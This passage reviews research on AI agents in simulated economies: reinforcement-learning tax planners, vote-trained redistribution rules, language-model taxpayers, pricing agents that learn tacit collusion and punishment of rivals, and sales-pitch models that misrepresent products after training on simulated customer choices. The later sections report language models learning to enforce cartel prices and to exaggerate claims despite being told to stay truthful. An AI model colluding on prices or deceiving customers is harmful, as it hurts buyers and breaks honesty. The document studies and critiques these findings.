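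The 2021 and 2022 versions also trained planners on a second score, an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to workers with lower incomes. This score does include effort. The two scores led to similar tax rates with four workers but different rates with ten, when rates were lower overall under equality times productivity.

The choice of score also affected which existing tax system looked better. A tax from economic theory always scored higher than a version of the American federal tax on weighted utility, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity.

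The layout of the map also affected the tax policy, along with the definition of fairness. In some runs, the designers divided the map with water and gave only certain workers access to both wood and stone. When the two most skilled workers had this access, the planner taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins more lightly than incomes below 84. When they did not, it taxed the higher incomes more heavily. The score was equality times productivity in both cases.

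### The comparison with the Saez formula

The tax from economic theory uses a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For someone with income *z*, the marginal rate is

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

*G* is the weight society gives to people earning more than *z*, and *a* describes how incomes are distributed around *z*. The elasticity of income, *e*, measures how much more people earn when they can keep a larger share of their income. The tax rate depends heavily on *e*. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, the rate is 31 per cent when *e* is 0.87 and 12 per cent when *e* is 3.

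In the 2020 preprint, equality times productivity was 16 per cent higher under the learned tax than under the Saez tax. Compared with no tax, the learned tax raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. The comparison with the Saez tax favoured the learned tax, because the team had trained the planner on the same measure used to compare them. The Saez formula used weights of one over income, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it did not explicitly optimise this measure.

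For the later versions, the team tried many elasticities in the formula and kept the one that scored best, but the learned tax still scored higher. In the four-worker economy, the best elasticity was about 3, although a standard statistical estimate from the simulated incomes gave 0.87.

| Gain over the Saez tax, 2022 | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | more than 12% | 8.6% |
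| Weighted utility | more than 8% | 2% |

Trade explains at least part of the gain. Saez's analysis assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder makes it buy less wood and stone, which lowers the earnings of the poorer workers who sell them. The planner can learn this effect from experience. In a simpler economy without trade, where each worker decides only how much to work, the planner's tax nearly matched the formula's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the difference as within statistical noise. The match is good evidence that the training method works, but the larger gains with trade show only that the learned tax suits an economy where gatherers sell to builders.

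The 2022 paper's four-worker economy produced an unusual tax, with marginal rates highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. The best-paid workers learned to exploit rates that fall as income rises by alternating between high and low incomes. For example, if the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. The learned tax still scored highest despite this tactic.

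### Human players in a simpler game

Zheng and colleagues also tried the tax on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order, and players received more money if they earned more utility. The team used one fixed set of learned rates that had done well in the simulation, without retraining the planner. They divided the bracket boundaries by three because people earned less than the trained workers.

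On equality times productivity, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax, and only its advantage over having no tax was statistically significant. The 16 per cent gain from the simulation did not reappear. In a second batch of games, the learned tax did significantly better than all three alternatives on a weighted utility score.

The experiment left out trade because the team could not find an interface that people found usable enough. It therefore could not test whether the learned tax handles the link between builders and gatherers better than the formula. Only building counted as effort, whereas for the simulated workers moving and gathering counted too. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, mainly due to connection failures and inactive players. That is understandable, but earnings are part of the score, so the rule could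 also have removed games in which a tax discouraged people from working.

People also blocked one another's access to materials and trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. The preprint attributes this partly to the lack of trade, since the trained workers had more to gain from buying and selling than from keeping others out. The 2021 version does not include the human experiment.

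### What the simulated economy leaves out

Every worker starts with no coins, so nobody inherits wealth. There are no firms, and nobody bargains over pay. Workers can shift income from one year to another but cannot hide it or move abroad. Adding some of these missing features would probably change the learned tax, and Saez's formula helps us guess how.

More ways to avoid tax would make reported income respond more strongly to the tax rate. This higher elasticity would lower the rate the formula gives, and a trained planner would presumably learn to set a lower rate too.

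Bargaining could have the opposite effect on top tax rates. In the simulation, a worker earns more only by producing or selling more. If some people could instead bargain for a larger share of what others produce, taxing high pay would reduce production less, and the planner could set higher top rates.

The effect of inheritance is harder to predict. The score depends on the coins people own, but the planner can tax only what they earn in a year. It might raise income tax to make up for unequal starting wealth. But heirs who already have many coins gain less from earning another, so they might respond by working less. The effect of firms depends on what they could do, such as cutting wages or relabelling pay as profit, and is hard to guess without a simulation.

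Few people argue that a government should use the tax. A commentary published by Brookings, an American research institute, notes that most tax models infer people's responses from earlier research, whereas the responses behind this tax came from a simplified game economy. It says the results are unlikely to enter American law. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world and that policymaking would need more realistic simulations. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), likewise calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies.

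The claims about method are more debatable. The team writes that its approach avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that past data cannot show how people will behave under a new policy. The simulated workers do relearn their behaviour whenever the tax changes, which is an advantage over fixed rules. But the designers still chose the workers' reward and the responses available to them. The 2022 paper defends modelling people as rational by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and recur every year. A study at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested a similar assumption in a different game.

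### Training a policy to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to divide money in a way that people would vote for. They did not choose a formula for fairness.

Four players each receive coins at the start of every round. One gets 10 and the others get between 2 and 10, depending on the version of the game. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule then divides it. If the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, the fund grows from 16 to 25.6. A rule that Koster and colleagues call libertarian pays players in proportion to the number of coins they put in, so the rich player gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each. A liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in. Everyone then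 gets 6.4, so the rich player, who put in 10, has reason to stop contributing.

The researchers first collected data from people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. In pilot games, the best predictor of a real player's vote was their payout relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis. The researchers then used RL to search for the redistribution rule that won the most simulated votes. Finally, new human players tried the learned rule and a rival for ten rounds each and voted on which to play again.

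| Rival to the learned rule | Share of votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational simulated players | 57.2% |

The learned rule pays players roughly according to the share of their own coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half. It did not win when starting coins were most unequal. It got 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule in that case, which was not a reliable difference.

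The last row of the table is relevant to the defence of rational workers. For this rival rule, the team replaced the imitated humans with simulated players that learned to maximise their own return. The resulting rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, as might be expected of a program trained to win a majority. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well. Rational players were therefore a good substitute for people in one version of the game and a poor one in the others, and a designer could not have known this without testing people.

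### What the voters decide and what the designer still decides

Voting lets the people in the economy, rather than the designer, decide how to trade equality against total income. In the three-economies example, suppose the same people are poorest, middle and richest throughout, and each votes for the economy that gives them the highest income. The economy with incomes of 9, 20 and 40 would beat either of the others by two votes to one. Multiplying equality by productivity also ranks this economy first, but voting doesn't require the designer to choose that formula.

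The voting model used in training still amounts to a welfare function. One more coin raises a player's relative payout by 0.5 if they started with 2 coins, but by only 0.1 if they started with 10, so paying the poorer player usually wins votes with fewer coins. The weights that Zheng and colleagues gave to poor workers have a similar effect, but they chose those weights themselves, whereas Koster and colleagues inferred theirs from how people voted.

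The designer still decides that each player has one vote, that three poorer players face one richer player, and that luck determines who starts with more coins. The program can redistribute the fund but not the coins players keep. It has no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule easier to explain but prevented it from rewarding a player's past generosity. All the players came from Britain and the United States, and they voted on rules they had experienced without being told how the rules worked.

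Majority voting can also harm minorities. Koster and colleagues say this is less of a problem in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority, and they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective if others use the method more widely. Deciding whom to protect and by how much would return part of the choice to the designer.

### Language models as taxpayers

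Researchers have continued to build tax simulations, some with language models as the planner or the taxpayers. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set taxes and reports a better social outcome than the Saez tax in its own simulation. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) applies RL at several levels to a tax game with multiple groups.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulate 100 workers with a small language model. Each worker's skill comes from a distribution that matches American census income data, which is more realistic than four assigned skills. A worker reads a description of its situation and chooses how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acts as the planner, which reads the results of earlier taxes and proposes changes. Neither the workers nor the planner are retrained, and they improve only because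 the program adds past results to their instructions.

The wording of the planner's instructions is part of its learning procedure. When told to explore new taxes and then settle on the best, the planner reached 84.9 per cent of the highest welfare the team considered possible. Without the instruction to settle, it reached 63 per cent. The abstract reports higher welfare than under the Saez tax, but the paper's list of contributions claims only similar welfare.

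The designers still set the score, which divides each worker's utility by its income before tax and adds up the results. Zheng and colleagues rescaled such income-based weights to sum to 1, but the formula in *LLM Economist* leaves them unscaled. Taken literally, this formula can give a higher score when a worker earns less. With no tax and $\eta$ at 0.5, a worker with an income of 100 adds 0.18 to the score before effort is counted, and a worker with an income of 50 adds 0.24.

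In some runs the workers also have political opinions. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. A worker dissatisfied with the tax loses utility, and the designers wanted the penalty to be large enough that a rate one bracket out of line would halve the worker's utility. The planner therefore has to please the characters as well as raise their incomes. In another version the workers vote each year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. Unlike the voters in the final test by Koster and colleagues, these voters are language models playing characters. The census data describe people's incomes and occupations but not their views on tax, so the votes depend on opinions that came from the character descriptions or the model.

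## Pricing agents: how the rivals met in training decide what is learned

The designers of the simulated economies had to decide what counted as a good outcome. That decision is simpler for a simulated seller, because its reward is its profit. But the most profitable price depends on how rivals respond, so the same seller can learn different behaviour depending on which rivals it trains against.

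Firms already leave pricing to software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. They wanted to know whether such programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it might not cover prices kept high this way.

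### Two sellers learning by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers with similar but not identical products. Each product costs 1 to supply, and both sellers set their prices at the same moment in every period. The share of customers who buy from seller *i* is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Demand shifts smoothly with price, so a seller that undercuts its rival wins some of the rival's customers but not all of them. Each seller earns about 0.22 per customer in the market at the Nash price of about 1.47, and about 0.34 at the monopoly price of about 1.92, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. But each seller has a reason to undercut the monopoly price, because if it alone cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.73, its profit rises to 0.40 and its rival's falls to 0.24.

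The sellers learn by Q-learning, a simple form of RL that keeps a table of scores. A seller can charge 15 different prices and remembers the two prices from the previous period. Its table has one entry for each of its 15 prices in each of the 225 situations it can remember, or 3,375 in all. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the seller updates one entry:

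$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price the seller charged, $\pi$ the profit it made and *s′* the situation that followed. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on new information, and $\delta$, set at 0.95, determines how much later profits count. The sellers chose prices at random at first, and did so less and less often over time. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

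Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. The profit index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 in the combination they studied most closely, and fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

### High prices with and without punishment

A seller might keep its price high because it expects its rival to respond to a cut in a way that costs more than the cut earns, or because it never learned that a cut would be profitable. Economists call only the first case collusion, because there the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Both cases can produce identical prices, and earlier simulations had mostly reported prices or profits, which are not enough to distinguish them.

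Calvano and colleagues took trained sellers, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both return to their learned behaviour. When the two had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it, typically by 3 to 4 per cent. After a small cut, both sellers' prices fell further in the next period, which suggests punishment rather than a gradual return to the usual price.

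They also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Sellers without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and they made only modest extra profits. A seller that ignores future profits is not deterred by the threat of a response. When the sellers gave little weight to the future ($\delta$ = 0.35), the profit index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from restricting them to 15 prices. This is good evidence that punishment supported most of the high profits in this simulation.

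### How much comes from the learning method

Q-learning can also produce high prices without any punishment. Calvano and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which firms chose how much to produce. Firms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than the others, although they could not have been punishing rivals.

One explanation is that Q-learning updates only the score of the price just charged. Suppose two sellers have a cost of 4, every buyer compares prices and will pay up to 10, and equal prices split the buyers evenly. If both charge 10, each earns 3 per buyer on average. A seller that dropped to 9 would earn 5 per buyer. But if its rival was charging 8 when it last tried 9, it earned nothing, and its score for 9 may still be low. Once it stops experimenting, it stays at 10. A seller that also worked out what 9 would have earned against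 the rival's current price would switch to 9 at once.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this explanation on simulated sellers without memory. Collusion fell substantially when they gave the sellers the knowledge that customers buy less at higher prices, according to Conjeaud (2026) in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*. This knowledge lets a seller revise its scores for some prices it did not charge. The high prices in their simulation therefore depended on the designer leaving this knowledge out of the learning procedure.

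More experimenting should eventually correct outdated scores. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Xu and Zhao prove this for sellers without memory in markets where the cheapest seller takes every sale. Sellers that never experiment can stay at any shared price for ever, but if they keep experimenting at a low, constant rate, only the Nash price lasts in the long run.

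However, the long run may take extremely long to reach, and the time needed grows faster than exponentially as sellers give more weight to the future. This happens because every update includes the discounted score of the seller's best price, so a random trial of an unprofitably low price can raise that price's score. The seller then switches to the low price, earns too little, and returns to a higher one. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from trying unprofitable prices, the simulation reached the Nash price in a manageable time.

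Their proof does not cover the simulation by Calvano and colleagues, where sellers remember the last prices and an undercut wins only some of the customers. Removing memory from that simulation also removed most of the extra profit, which would be surprising if outdated scores were the main cause. But researchers also disagree about sellers with memory. According to Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), some researchers attribute the apparent reward and punishment to the way the algorithms learn, including Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel in *Artificial Collusion* (2026). Tran and Yu add that researchers also dispute what a response to a forced price cut proves.

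The designer's choice of exploration rate is another possible cause, since real firms would choose their own. Conjeaud lets each of two firms pick a rate before their memoryless algorithms start to play. In every equilibrium, both firms earn more than the Nash profit. A firm that experiments more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable and can exploit its slower rival, so both firms tend to experiment too much, which weakens collusion but does not remove it.

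Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, also let each firm choose its learning rate and discount factor, and simulated a million pairs of settings. When each firm chose the settings best for itself, prices ended only slightly above the competitive level. Strong collusion required someone to choose both firms' settings together. Carissimo and colleagues also counted profits made during learning, whereas Calvano and colleagues measured profits only after learning had finished, which left out the profits lost to experimenting.

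The time agents take to learn is also a practical objection. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a session took 850,000 periods on average, which is over 2,300 years if prices change daily and about 19 months if they change every minute. They acknowledge that the time scale is unresolved, but say that prices begin to rise much earlier. For evidence from real markets, Conjeaud cites a study that found signs of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017, though Xu and Zhao call this evidence indirect.

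Sellers in these simulations also usually face the same rival from the start of training to the end. Carissimo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down when trained algorithms met opponents they had not trained with. A high price may therefore depend on habits that two particular sellers developed together.

### Four tests for an enforced cartel

Tran and Yu studied language models as sellers, using a simulated financial market and the pricing game from Calvano and colleagues. They developed four tests of whether any agent enforces a high price.

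The first test forces a price cut in a copy of the market. The copy includes every agent's history and all the random draws still to come, so the two versions should differ only because of the cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and in the copy one of them has to charge 1.63 for one period. If the other then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has followed the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. A seller that maximises only immediate profit also follows part of a cut, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44. To count as enforcement, the response must therefore be larger than that, and the cut must not be profitable for the seller that made it.

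Language models pick their words partly at random, which makes exact copies difficult. When Tran and Yu made copies without forcing a price cut, models run on the researchers' own computers gave identical answers in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. Models accessed through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45 per cent, so their results are noisier.

Placebos are agents that have no reason to collude, such as sellers instructed to consider only the current period. They help check earlier work that looked for punishment in ordinary price records. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that one language model's price followed the other's previous price, and treated this as evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, when only the current period counted. The pattern can therefore arise without an intention to punish.

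A third test changes the scale of the market, and the financial market shows why this helps. Two traders learn an asset's value in each period and place orders, while other people trade at random. Large orders move the price against the traders, so a cartel would trade less than competitors. If random trading doubles, traders in any equilibrium should double their orders as well, whether or not they collude. Now suppose that each trader simply orders *b* times the asset's value. With *s* for the amount of random trading, an index of collusion with the usual endpoints (0 for Nash and 1 for a cartel) is

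$$\Delta = 4\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right)$$

A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned this rule in self-play with *b* equal to 1. The formula gives an index of 1.17 at *s* = 2, which looks like a cartel, and −1.66 at *s* = 1, which looks more competitive than the Nash outcome. The simulated traders scored 1.18 and −1.62. Someone who ran only the first market might have concluded that self-play teaches collusion. In the pricing game, Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by 10 for the same purpose.

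The last test is a positive control, which checks that the method detects punishment where it exists. Table-based Q-learners in the pricing game responded to a forced price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the forced cut lost money, in line with the 2020 results. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, also responded strongly when told to punish price cuts. But in the financial market, when traders could see only the total of all orders, those told to punish often reacted to random trading and showed no clear response to a real deviation. Failing to find punishment under those conditions is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

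The tests also clarify the dispute over Q-learning. In the financial market, Q-learners ended up 86 per cent of the way from the Nash outcome to the cartel outcome. Q-learning had produced punishment in the other market, but here, when one trader traded more, it profited and the others did not respond. Tran and Yu attribute the restraint to a learning error. If a large order happened to lose money, it got a low score and the trader stopped placing it. The restraint disappeared when the traders also updated the scores of orders they had not placed.

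### One language model and three training rivals

For their main experiment, Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to set prices. Its input is a description of the market and the last eight periods, and its output is a price. Before training, it charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13 per cent of the Nash profit.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs eight versions of the same 16-period session. It credits each price with that period's profit plus the discounted profit from later periods. It then makes a price more likely if it earned more than the average of the eight versions, and less likely if it earned less. If all eight versions choose the same price, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from them.

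Tran and Yu used three kinds of training rival:

- In self-play, the rival was a copy of the model.
- A tit-for-tat rival started at the monopoly price and then charged whatever the model had charged in the previous period.
- A cheating rival normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercut this by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. It stopped for ten periods if the model answered a cheat with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheat.

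They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10 per cent. The last column shows how the cut changed that seller's profit over nine periods, measured in single-period Nash profits. For the cheating rival, the table gives results from the first of nine training runs.

| Training rival | Price index | Profit relative to Nash | Response to the cut | Effect of the cut on profit |
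|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy (self-play) | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.47, and ignored what its rival did. Cutting this price lowers profit even though the rival does not respond, because the price is already near the best one. When Tran and Yu multiplied prices by 10, the model still added about 0.50, although the Nash markup was now 4.73, and its profit fell to 11 per cent of the Nash level. The model probably learned to ignore its rival because the copies it trained against never cheated systematically, so taking their prices into account brought no benefit.

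The model trained against a tit-for-tat rival learned to keep its price high, because a price cut wins customers for only one period before the rival matches it. But the rival never cuts first, so the model never had to respond to a cut and did not learn to. Two copies of the model both charge 2.00, twice their cost, and neither responds when the other undercuts it. Tran and Yu describe the model as having learned to be deterred but not to deter. All three training runs gave the same result.

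The model trained against the cheater did encounter price cuts, and learned to copy them. Copying was quickly profitable because the rival returned to the monopoly price in the next period whether or not the model had responded. Two copies of this model also charge 2.00. If one cuts its price by 10 per cent, the other matches the cut in full, and eight periods later its price is still down by 77 per cent of the cut. The model enforces a high price against its copy, although it was trained only to maximise its profit against a cheating rival.

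Prices and profits alone do not distinguish these two pairs. Tran and Yu also put one model of each kind into the same market, where both again charged 2.00. A regulator who saw only those prices would not know which model was keeping them high. When the rival was forced to cut its price, the cheater-trained model followed, and the rival lost 0.49. When the cheater-trained model cut its price, the other model did not respond, and the cheater-trained model gained 0.40.

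### How weak the enforcement is

The result in the last row of the table is not typical of the nine runs with the cheating rival. Copies from seven runs held a high price. A 10 per cent cut lost money in only four of these, with a loss of just 0.06 in two of them, and it paid in the other three. Copies from the fourth and ninth runs could not keep prices high. One pair undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the other often ended up selling at cost after one copy cut its price unprovoked.

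Even in the enforcing pairs, price cuts of 2 and 5 per cent raised a seller's profit, while cuts of 20 per cent lowered it. The sellers were charging 2.00, which is above the monopoly price of 1.92, so both could gain from a slightly lower price, even if the rival followed. This means neither seller was charging the best price available to it, and the pair was not in equilibrium.

Cuts of 10 per cent are close to the dividing line, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose each seller always copies the other's last price. After a cut, the sellers take turns being the cheaper one. The seller that made the cut gains 0.395 of a Nash profit in its first period and loses 0.434 in the second, and this repeats. With a discount factor $\gamma$, its total gain is

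$$\frac{0.395-0.434\,\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is negative only if $\gamma$ is above 0.91. At 0.95, which Tran and Yu used in the main test, the cut loses 0.18 if the exchange continues forever. But it gains 0.20 over nine periods, because the seller is cheaper in five of them and more expensive in four. In the three high-priced runs where a cut was profitable, the copies did pass the cut back and forth in this way. The count of four enforcing runs may therefore depend partly on when the test stopped.

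One version of the model, trained against the cheater to maximise only immediate profit, settled at the Nash price. When Tran and Yu forced two copies of this version to charge 2.00 and then cut one copy's price, the other lowered its own by only 0.11. The model therefore learned to copy price cuts only when it trained against a rival that cheated and its reward counted later profits.

### Why the model did not discover the price war

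Tran and Yu designed the cheating rival so that a price war would be profitable. One war costs 27 per cent of a Nash profit, but it stops the cheating for ten periods. Over a session, answering every cheat with a war earns 5 per cent more than matching it. None of the language models learned to respond this way unaided.

The cause was that the model hardly ever tried a war, not that the reward was delayed. Each of the nine runs contained only 5 to 23 wars in about 40,000 answers to a cheat, so the eight versions of a session usually contained no war to compare with the other answers. If a model that normally matched cheats had fought a war early in the session, it would have earned about one Nash profit more by the end, and training would have credited the war with this gain despite the delay.

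A language model can find matching by chance much more easily than a price war, because the prompt contains the rival's last price, which the model can copy, but not the price needed for a war. When Tran and Yu added a line giving 1.34 as a reference price, most of the trained models started at exactly that price, before anyone had cheated. They were copying the number and had not learned to use it as a punishment. Training with the line in place did not help either. The model undercut from the start, the rival stopped cheating, and the price settled at the Nash level.

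Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, did not try the war more often. Switching to a training method that can learn even when all the sampled answers agree made no difference, and neither did making the war more valuable. Against rivals that cheated more often, a war would have earned 9 to 19 per cent more than any alternative, but the model stopped charging high prices and charged the Nash price instead.

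Table-based Q-learners, which try every available price at random, learned to fight the price war in 49 of 50 runs. They needed three million periods, about 30 times as many as the language model had. With 100,000 or 300,000 periods, only one learner in 50 fought any wars. The list of available prices also mattered. The lowest price in the original game by Calvano and colleagues is about 1.43, while a war requires 1.37 or less, so Q-learners restricted to that list could only match the cheats. A designer who chose the list for convenience would have unknowingly ruled out the best response.

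### What happened when training included price wars

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war, and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs the model learned to start price wars, which made up 30 to 58 per cent of its own responses to cheating by the end. In the first run, the rival cheated 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash level.

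Two variations show that the model learned this only when the forced wars were a response to cheating and counted in the update. When the wars were left out of the update, the model learned nothing from them, although the rival cheated somewhat less. When Tran and Yu forced the same low price at times when nobody had cheated, the model learned to charge it occasionally without provocation, but almost never in response to cheating.

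Even then, what the model learned was often narrow. The cheating rival in training always cut from the monopoly price of 1.92, but two copies of the trained model settled at 2.00. In two of the four runs, the copies fought after a 20 per cent cut from 1.92 but merely matched the same cut from 2.00. In a third, they fought early in a session but not later, probably because the prompt shows the period number and training sessions lasted only 16 periods. A 10 per cent cut from 2.00 was profitable in all three of these runs. In the fourth run, the copies fought in every situation Tran and Yu tested, and the same 10 per cent cut lost the cutter 2.17 times the Nash profit.

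Learning to punish could also harm the sellers, because a punishment that restrains a scripted cheater can start an endless price war between two sellers that both use it. When Tran and Yu forced three wars per hundred answers instead of ten, the model again learned to fight, but in one of two runs its copies undercut each other faster and faster until they were selling at or below cost.

### How far the results carry over

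These findings come from small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, trained briefly in markets with two learning or scripted participants. Nine runs are also too few to establish how common enforcement is, since the four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. Among the other models that Tran and Yu trained against the same cheater, three of nine pairs enforced a high price.

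Some of the learned behaviour depended on the price units used in training. When all prices were multiplied by 10, two of the seven high-priced pairs dropped their prices to around cost. The test also forces a price cut for only one period, so it would miss a seller that punishes only repeated undercutting. It also requires a copy of the market, and an outside investigator could not easily copy a real one.

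Larger models can behave differently without any training in the market. Tran and Yu instructed nine untrained language models to set prices, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some open models did so in up to 16 per cent of theirs, but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price. Tran and Yu could not determine whether GPT-5.2 punished because of the model itself or the memory files it could use to keep notes between periods.

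## Sales models trained on simulated customers

The sellers in the pricing studies could change only their prices. A seller that writes its own advertising can also win customers by making false claims about its product, and whether it learns to do so depends partly on what customers can do about such claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write sales pitches for simulated customers who could do nothing about false claims. They conclude that competing for customers makes models less honest, even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

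### How the training worked

El and Zou used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took 1,024 descriptions of electronics from Amazon for training and another 1,024 for testing. Training had four steps:

1. The model read a product description and wrote two one-paragraph pitches, reasoning before each. Its instructions told it to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".
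2. Twenty simulated customers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read both pitches, commented on them and chose one.
3. The program kept the pitch that most customers chose and discarded the other.
4. El and Zou fine-tuned the model to make the winning pitch, and the reasoning before it, more likely.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, which might reveal what made a pitch work. Both methods minimise the loss

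$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(m_w \mid a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a text, *a* is the product description, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the pitches, $m_w$ is the winner and $t_i$ is the comment from customer *i*. Text feedback sets $\lambda$ to 1, and rejection fine-tuning leaves out the second term. Neither term measures whether the pitch is true.

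Each customer played a character described in a short biography. Some characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, came from films. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They also trained models to write election speeches and social-media posts.

### Small gains and small harms

El and Zou measured sales by comparing each trained model's pitches with those of the same model before training. A win rate of 50 per cent is a tie. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for misrepresentation three times, and the table gives the average.

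| Customers | Model | Training | Win rate | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
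| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, which is Llama's win rate of 56.3 per cent minus 50. Every customer had to buy and both pitches were for the same product, so training moved sales from one seller to the other without increasing the total.

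The abstract pairs a 6.3-point gain with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points and misrepresented 5.7 per cent more often with rejection fine-tuning, compared with 5.9 points and 14.0 per cent with text feedback. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language. Only the social-media figures come from a single model and method.

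The 14.0 per cent rise, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. It comes entirely from one of the three checks, in which GPT-4o flagged 18 pitches before training and 28 after. In each of the other two, it flagged 26 both before and after. The evidence is better for Llama with text feedback and demographic customers, where misrepresentation rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent and GPT-4o flagged more pitches in every check after training than in any check before it.

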